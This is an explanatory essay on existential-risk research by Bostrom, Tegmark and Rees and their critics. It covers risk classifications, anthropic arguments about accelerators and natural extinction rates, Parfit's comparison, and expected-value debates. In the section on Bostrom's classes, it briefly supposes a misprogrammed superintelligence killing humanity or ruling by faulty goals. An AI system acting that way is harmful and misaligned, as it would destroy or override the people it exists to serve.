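# Human-made existential risk: the work of Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Martin Rees, and its critics

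## What is an existential risk, and how did it become a subject of research?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Both the term and the small research field that studies such risks date from the start of this century. The field's members come from philosophy, physics, computer science, biology and economics. Most of them think the gravest dangers come from human activity rather than from asteroids, volcanoes or other natural hazards. Three of the field's best-known authors are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees. They agree on much, but they are not all concerned about the same loss.

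### Bostrom's definition

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom started with ordinary misfortunes and sorted them by scope and intensity. Scope is whether they endanger one person, a group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly they harm each victim. Victims can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, even if it is terrible. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance to live as they would wish. Bostrom counted life imprisonment and permanent enslavement as terminal. Together, scope and intensity give six kinds of risk, each shown here with an example.

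| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom used the new term "existential risk" only for risks that are both global and terminal. He wrote that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

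This definition excludes even a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, but he thought an all-out war between the United States and Russia might qualify. He added that an endurable risk can still be very serious.

Bostrom puts these risks in a category of their own mainly because societies cannot learn to handle them by trial and error, as they did with epidemics, dangerous animals and industrial accidents. Societies suffered those many times and improved their defences after each one, but an existential disaster allows no second attempt. A few of these dangers have milder versions to study (small asteroids strike more often than large ones), but most of the serious ones have no precedent. Bostrom's other reason is that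 protection against existential risk is a global public good. A country that pays for it keeps only a small share of the benefit, since the rest goes to other countries and to people not yet born, so every country has an incentive to pay too little. Both arguments hold up reasonably well whatever one thinks of the particular scenarios on his list.

### From bangs and whimpers to technological maturity

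Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names he drew mostly from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, in which the world ends with a whimper and not a bang. Three of the classes depend on the idea of posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives, thanks to technology.

A bang is the fairly sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom listed eleven kinds in rough order of probability, with the misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. In a crunch, human life goes on but permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal and oil needed to rebuild industry, or a stable world government might end technical progress. A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only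 a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. This could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field, and used it to impose their own peculiar values on everyone else. In a whimper, which takes longer, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, perhaps under the pressure of competition, until the things that people value have almost disappeared.

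The classes sort risks by outcome, not by cause. A badly programmed superintelligence counts as a bang if it kills everybody and as a shriek if it runs the world according to faulty goals. A nuclear war would be a bang if it killed everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt. If they did rebuild, it would not have been an existential catastrophe.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworked the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new grid separates harm to everyone alive from harm that reaches across generations, and it counts a risk as existential if it would do crushing harm to all or almost all future generations. Bostrom also replaced the colourfully named classes with new ones based on technological maturity, which he defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A mature civilisation could presumably settle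 other star systems with self-copying probes, rework human biology and build artificial minds. It need not do any of these things, as long as it easily could.

In the new scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had and can never be corrected. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

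Bostrom divided some of these categories further. Under stagnation, civilisation could collapse and never recover, progress could level off somewhat above the present level, or collapse and recovery could alternate for a very long time. He did not find these equally plausible. For a collapse to be permanent, there must be some reason why the survivors would not rebuild, given enough time. Repeated collapse needs an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every civilisation that reaches a certain level but never strong enough to wipe out the species. One of his examples of flawed realization is a rich and capable world in which machines have replaced people but have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. A good start that was bound to decay would also count, for instance if humanity split into rival factions that could never again be brought to cooperate. He included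 subsequent ruination for completeness, since people today can do little about it except help to get the start right.

Permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if nobody experiences anything they would call a disaster. An example would be ten billion people living in peace and good health, with technology a little better than today's, until the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable about a billion years from now. Bostrom describes stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

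Bostrom had already listed "technological arrest" among the crunches in his earlier paper, where he wrote that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself amount to an existential disaster. The 2013 paper made this idea central to the classification. It also replaced the word "posthuman", which implied a particular picture of what people should become, with a measure of capability. Critics object that the definition still contains a contested ideal of progress.

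Bostrom concedes that the concept depends partly on value judgements. One could tell from the facts alone whether humanity had died out or stagnated, but calling a realization flawed requires some view of what a good future would contain. He also uses "humanity" in an unusual sense, to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth. Descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count, and he suggests that permanently preventing such a change might itself be a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is also not bad by definition, since one might conceivably prevent something worse. A reader can reject much of this and still take the risk of extinction seriously. Bostrom noted in 2013 that most discussion had dealt only with extinction.

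### Risks that turn out to have been impossible

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air and burn off the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study of the question. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of a risk of human extinction.

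Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb test could not have set the air on fire. Bostrom still calls it the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. In his 2013 paper, he gives the example of someone standing before a dark cave who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. That person faces a risk even if the cave is empty. Bostrom is using probability in a subjective sense, as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence available at the time.

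The size of a risk therefore depends on when it is assessed, because the evidence changes. The calculations made before the test could lower the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even though they changed nothing about the bomb or the air. It also follows that a danger deserves some attention if nobody can yet rule it out, even if it has not been shown to be real. How much attention it deserves still depends on how probable it is.

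This may count too many fears as existential risks. In many fields there is some outside check on subjective estimates. Bostrom mentioned betting odds as one possibility, but observed that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting. In a note to the 2013 paper, he granted that people of earlier centuries may have had reasonable grounds, given what they knew, to fear that a plague or a comet would end the world. He added that the same was perhaps true of religious doomsdays, which believers tried to avert by prayer, sacrifice or persecuting witches. The safeguard is the appeal to an ideally reasonable observer. Its strength seems to depend on whether careful people with the same evidence would arrive at similar numbers, and with technologies that do not exist yet, there is little to make them agree.

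Bostrom extends the same reasoning from facts to values. If people are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but are sure that it would not be good, they have a reason to avoid it. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, there would still be a serious risk that the future that looked best when they chose it was in fact dismally flawed.

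To compare risks, the field relies on expected value. One takes each possible outcome of a choice, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *v* is its value. A vaccination programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. A safety measure with one chance in 1,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people has an expected value of 10,000 lives, ten times as much, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

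Most of the field's arguments about priorities rest on the idea that a small probability, multiplied by an enormous loss, can outweigh a probable but moderate harm. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It depends on such a calculation, with a very high value placed on the future. The method is standard in decision theory for ordinary gambles, but it is less clear that it should govern choices in which the probability is minute and the stakes are astronomical. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems.

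### The precursors

Writers had imagined the end of the human race long before anyone made it a research topic. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man in 1805, and Mary Shelley later wrote another. Nuclear weapons made the subject a concern for scientists. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto warning that a war with the new bombs might end humankind, and it led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists on disarmament. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed a much wider range of dangers in *The End of the World* (1996). Four years later the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the species, and that researchers should consider giving up some lines of work. Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent, and he thanked Leslie for comments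 on his paper and Joy for discussions. He added a definition that reached beyond extinction, a classification, and the claim that all these dangers belonged to one subject.

Bostrom also complained that hardly anybody studied existential risk. In 2002 he wrote that there was more scholarship on the life of the dung fly. In 2013 he supported the complaint with a count from Scopus, a database of academic papers, which listed about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The count is a rough measure because, as he pointed out in a note, a great deal of research bears on particular dangers, such as nuclear war or disease, without using his vocabulary. Few studies considered the dangers together.

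### Three authors and three institutions

Bostrom studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. His first book, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), is about observation selection effects, which distort evidence because only survivors are there to observe it. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about the dangers of machines that outthink people. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give life meaning if technology solved most practical problems.

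In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The journalist Tom Ough recounts its rise and fall in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, under a headline that credits the institute with the concept of existential risk. The concept dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which the institute marks as earlier work in its own list of publications.

The most detailed account of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, a member of its staff, who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute began with three years of funding from James Martin, a donor who thought of this century as "make or break". At first it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for it. In 2008, a conference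 and an edited book, both called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, brought the scattered researchers together. The institute's turn to artificial intelligence was something of an accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and the book became *Superintelligence*. Large grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy followed, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute grew to about 40 people.

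The institute then declined quickly. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze its hiring and fundraising, which left much of the 2018 grant unspent. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and he reports that the paperwork to release one small grant, which the funder and the university had already approved, took 308 emails. The university said less. In a statement included in the online post *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, it referred to a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. The published reasons for the closure therefore come mostly from people who lost by it, and deserve some caution. Bostrom left Oxford after the closure, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported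 in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. The institute's largest team had already become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021.

Martin Rees is an astrophysicist at Cambridge and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He reached a wide audience with *Our Final Century* (2003) and returned to the subject in *On the Future* (2018). In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype. The centre is still open, though its Oxford counterpart has closed. Rees has retired as Astronomer Royal, though many descriptions still give him the title. He held the honorary post for 30 years, according to UKRI's *STFC's Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, and the British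 government named the space physicist Michele Dougherty as his successor in *Astronomer Royal* (2025).

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote about physics in *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) and then about AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns, gives grants and sponsors research. The institute held an influential conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and another at Asilomar, California, in 2017.

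The circles around Bostrom, Tegmark and Rees overlap a good deal. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote a paper together in 2005 on the probability of a doomsday catastrophe, and Rees commented on Bostrom's 2013 paper. The Cambridge centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from the Oxford institute. Researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. Agreement among the three men is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

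Their aims still differ. Bostrom writes about the whole future of intelligent life, over millions or billions of years. Rees writes mostly about whether civilisation will get through this century without a grave setback, and Tegmark has in recent years written mostly about AI. If a pandemic killed a billion people and the world recovered within fifty years, Rees would see it as a central example of what humanity must prevent. In Bostrom's grid it would be global but endurable, and so not existential, however terrible. Researchers use a looser term, global catastrophic risk, for dangers of serious worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible, and this covers much of what Rees fears.

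## Why do they expect the main danger to come from technology and not from nature?

Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and epidemics for some two thousand centuries. If natural hazards were likely to destroy it in any given century, they would almost certainly have done so by now. This track-record argument cannot give the same reassurance about technology, because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and some of the machines and organisms that worry Bostrom, Tegmark and Rees do not exist yet.

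Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2002, alongside his survey of particular dangers. In each of his four classes, the risk he ranked highest came from human activity. He left supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes off his list of ways humanity could die out because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone. He kept asteroids near the bottom of the list. One more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and he thought it would probably have to be three to ten kilometres wide to end human life. He also listed natural disease, but noted that modern travel, the food trade and city life help new infections spread.

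Humanity's long record of surviving natural disasters may mislead, because only a species that survived can check its record. Suppose natural disasters sterilise almost every planet on which life begins. The few planets with observers would still have long histories of survival, and the observers might wrongly conclude that the universe is safe. Bostrom raised this observation selection effect against his own argument. He also wondered whether people in a very dangerous universe should expect to live at an earlier, more primitive stage of history, in which case a long record would still be some evidence of safety. He thought that settling the question would require a theory of which observers to compare oneself with, and that no such theory existed.

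### Could a particle accelerator destroy the Earth?

Survivorship bias is most serious for disasters that leave no witnesses and no ruins. In 2000 a group of physicists examined whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, could cause such a disaster. They considered three possibilities. Collisions might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, and this "vacuum decay" would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They might produce a black hole that swallowed the planet. Or they might create a stable "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into the same exotic material.

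The main reassurance is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years at energies above those of accelerators. Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut argued in *Nature* in 1983 that if such a collision could trigger vacuum decay, one should have done so already. Bostrom found this fairly comforting, but he noted that something other than energy might matter, and that an experiment might combine the ingredients in a new way. The argument also relies on the fact that we are still here.

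For strangelets, one can look at the Moon instead, since cosmic rays strike it too. Its survival is only weak evidence that the danger is below the physicists' stated limits. A calculation in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) implies that, even if the danger were as great as those limits allowed, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of lasting until now.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that did not depend on our own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they pointed to the other planets in the solar system, none of which has collapsed or turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years. People could have been here to notice if one had. This evidence would still depend on our survival if the destruction of one planet would also have destroyed the Earth, for instance by sending out dangerous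 particles. But stars would catch such particles more easily than planets do, and astronomers see many stars more than ten billion years old.

Vacuum decay escapes this test. Because it travels at the speed of light, nobody could see that it had destroyed another part of the universe until it arrived here as well. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay strikes any given region at a constant rate, on average once every τ years (the Greek letter tau). The chance that a region escapes for a time t is then

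P(survival to t) = e^(−t/τ)

If τ is one billion years, about 37% of regions last for a billion years, but fewer than 1 in 20,000 last for ten billion. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang, and reweighted it by the chance of survival:

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Here f(t) is the share of all habitable planets that formed at time t, and f*(t) is the share among planets that have observers. The calculation does not require knowing how long intelligence takes to evolve. If a planet forms at time t and produces observers a time s later, its region must survive for t + s. The chance of that is e^(−t/τ) multiplied by e^(−s/τ), and the second factor cancels out because it is the same for early and late planets.

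If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times as likely to reach a given age as one that formed when the Earth did, 9.1 billion years after it. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is longer than that. The lower limit is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 2.5 billion at 95%. Several of their assumptions, such as a constant rate of catastrophe and the estimate of planet formation, could be off by 10 or 20%, but errors of that size would not change their general conclusion.

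The limit for accelerators follows in one more step. Tegmark and Bostrom took from the Brookhaven report the estimate that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If nature causes at most one per billion years, the annual risk from accelerators is at most

1/10⁹ × 1/10³ = 1/10¹²

or one in a trillion. This repairs the weak point in the argument of Hut and Rees, because the Earth's late formation is evidence that cosmic rays are harmless even if one sets aside the bare fact of survival. The figure does assume that the analysis contains no mistake, and the chance of a mistake is surely far greater than one in a trillion.

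### Kent's objection

Within days, the physicist Adrian Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that the calculation contained a fundamental error. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so we can't infer the rate from when it formed. The reweighting makes sense only if a catastrophe at any time since the Big Bang could also have prevented planets from forming later. Kent thought this was untrue of most of the dangers that Tegmark and Bostrom discussed. For example, a strangelet that arrived before the solar system existed would probably not still have been there when it formed.

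Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, he wrote, the Brookhaven report showed only that the accelerator risk was less than a tenth of the natural one, which would make the limit a hundred times weaker. He also denied that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small", as Tegmark and Bostrom had called it. For the six billion people then alive, an annual risk of that size means 0.006 expected deaths a year, or one in about 170 years. Kent argued that this was far out of line with established policy on hazards such as radiation, even without counting the future generations who would never live.

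Two days later Kent withdrew the comment without giving a reason and promised a revised version. Tegmark and Bostrom dated their expanded paper the same day, 18 December 2005, and thanked Kent among others for spotting loopholes. They use the survival of planets and stars to limit the estimated risk from black holes and strangelets, and the Earth's formation date to limit the risk from vacuum decay. That seems to answer Kent's main objection, since a region that has undergone vacuum decay cannot go on to form planets. They do not answer his other two objections. They still use the factor of 1,000, on the stated assumption that it is correct, and still describe the result as reassuringly small.

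Tegmark and Bostrom noted that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as those from nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology, so "we still have plenty to worry about". Particle accelerators are an exception because similar collisions occur in nature, whereas nuclear war has no natural equivalent.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

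The 2005 limit also leaves out natural disasters that would kill every human being without sterilising the planet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, dealt with these by going back to humanity's own record. Their method covers hazards that nobody has thought of yet, because it uses only the length of time that people have survived. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). For a risk of 6.9 in 100,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 14,000, and a record of 200,000 years, this gives

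e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = e^(−13.8) ≈ 1 in a million

At a rate that high, our chance of surviving this long would have been one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been one in ten, so the case against that rate is much weaker. The upper limit on the rate falls if one starts the count from older fossils or includes the whole human genus.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of survival | Annual risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
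|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year adds up to about 0.7%, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to a little over 0.1%. These are upper limits, so the true figure could be much lower. These limits hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history.

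Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals, at which a species would last about 560,000 years on average. Human-like species in the fossil record typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Even on a generous count, there have been only 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

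Supervolcanic eruptions evidently do not usually kill off humanity. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, nearly as frequent as extinctions could be under the most cautious limit. The largest of the past two million years was Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. A footnote in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that it left only about 1,000 people alive. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and that most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. The apes are useful evidence because we could have been around to study them even if Toba had nearly wiped them out.

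### The anthropic shadow

It is still unclear how far survivors can trust their own history. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and two researchers from the Oxford institute, Sandberg and Bostrom, argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented anyone from existing to count them. Their term "shadow" refers to the set of histories that no one could observe.

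They illustrated the claim with a simple model. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge eruption in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption in a given period, 450 have a fatal one, and 50 have one that humanity survives. Only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their records. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* presents a similar model, with a measure of the observers' overconfidence. If no one could survive an eruption, no surviving world would have one in its records, and Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that historical frequencies would then deserve no confidence.

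Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this worry. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step could happen at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is on average. This is because in a very dangerous world, only people who developed science unusually quickly would get that far, and they would look back on a short history, unlike ours.

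The correction becomes severe only if the step takes a fixed time. In that case we might learn nothing from a 200,000-year record, because no observer could have a shorter one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a fixed time implausible. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years earlier, so the timing seems to have been far from fixed.

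The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that no correction was needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that survivors of a dangerous world will usually see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. He adds that survival is also evidence that the world is not so dangerous, and that the two effects cancel out.

In the volcano model, a record might cover eleven periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. Among worlds that last eleven periods, this record is about four times as common if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 as it is if the chance is 1 in 11. The shadow argument relies on this effect. But a world with the higher chance is about 280 times less likely to last eleven periods, with a probability of about 0.14% against 39%. Together, the two effects favour the lower chance by about 70 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour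 a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by the same ratio.

Thomas also asks us to imagine a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human, she could have seen humanity die out. Yet both know the same history, and Thomas sees no reason why they should draw different conclusions from it about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, has a similar argument about a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. Observers who already know the planet's history learn nothing more about the risk by looking at the sky.

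Survivorship can still mislead in other cases. If a researcher seeks out centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, their reaching 100 is no evidence for the diet. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked them at random when they were young. Thomas argues that we cannot assume our own position is like the first case. His full argument depends on how to reason about one's own place among all the observers who might have existed. That question is disputed, and he concedes that his answer will be controversial.

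## How bad would extinction be, compared with a disaster that most people survive?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people would dispute that these run from best to worst, but Parfit asked whether the bigger difference is between the first and second or between the second and third. With about eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% would kill 7.9 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. If we count only deaths, the second outcome is nearly as bad as the third.

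Parfit expected most people to see it that way, but he thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was "very much greater". In the passage, which Bostrom quotes at length, Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, but the larger war would end human history close to its beginning.

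Schubert, Caviola and Faber found in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that Parfit was right about most people. They asked people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

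Other British participants saw altered versions of the question. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It was 50% when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences, and 77% when participants were told the survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The American answers shifted the same way, but by less, and the change for infertility was not statistically significant. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually think of the victims and overlook the future. The results suggest that Parfit's judgement depends on expecting the future to be long and good, though a poll can't show who is right.

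### From a billion years to maxipok

Bostrom turned Parfit's remark into a calculation in 2013. He assumed that a human life usually has positive value, that the values of different lives add up, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years between them, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, for instance from 10% to 9.999999%. Its expected value is

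10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

or a hundred million lives.

That was Bostrom's cautious estimate. If people settle other planets, he puts the total at 10³⁴ years of life or more. This assumes that one star in a thousand within reach has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. If future minds run mainly on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵⁴ years. He assumes that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Bostrom concedes that several of these inputs are debatable, but thinks errors of a few powers of ten would make little difference to the conclusion.

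Bostrom's most extreme example gives the computer estimate of 10⁵² ordinary lives only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying these numbers gives 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, though readers may reasonably question an argument whose conclusion survives an error that large.

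Maxipok follows from these sums. If the future is worth so much more than anything else at stake, the expected value of an action is roughly the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe multiplied by the value of that future. Nobody can do much to change that value, so one should try to raise the probability. Reaching that future sooner hardly matters by comparison, and Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief". He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral ends.

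Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Extinction is a possible outcome of every action, if only because a wave of vacuum decay that began a billion years ago could arrive at any moment. Maximin would therefore recommend whatever is best if extinction is imminent. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, which he finds implausible. Maxipok avoids this implication by taking account of how probable the catastrophe is.

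### What if the danger never passes?

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years once it has escaped the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts Bostrom's ethics and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, and asks what follows if the danger continues.

Suppose that each century of human existence has the value v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It obtains the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

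v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, this is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

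fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A high risk leaves more room for improvement now, but it also means that a later disaster will probably destroy whatever was saved, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Applied to Bostrom's first example, the model gives a much smaller gain than his hundred million lives. A century with a billion people in it contains about a billion lives. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point gains 10⁻⁸ × v/r, or 50 lives.

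One might reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in this value. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
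|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing extinction risk is worth more, but the gain is far larger for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high. Assuming that one action could lower the risk in every future century also adds little value for those who think it is high. Without growth, cutting a permanent risk from 20% to 18% per century is worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

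Extinction still matters. On the simplest version of the model, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth is worth a year of existence for the whole world, which is a great deal but not astronomical. The result is most awkward for people who say both that the danger is very high and that reducing it matters incomparably more than anything else.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that civilisations enter a "time of perils" when they acquire the means to destroy themselves, and that some of them get through it. Bostrom similarly compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket would be fairly safe on the launch pad or in space, but it can't hover, and burning less fuel would make it crash.

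Bostrom also gives reasons to expect humanity to be safe once it reaches technological maturity. A disaster on any one planet could not reach all of humanity's settlements, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats.

Thorstad adapts his model to this idea. The risk is r in each of N perilous centuries and then falls to a lower level, s, for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

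fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period, which is always less than v. The part after it is the gain from reaching safety, which is the added chance of surviving this century multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. This second gain can be very large, but only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. With a 20% risk during the perilous period, a 10% cut this century has the following value.

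| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
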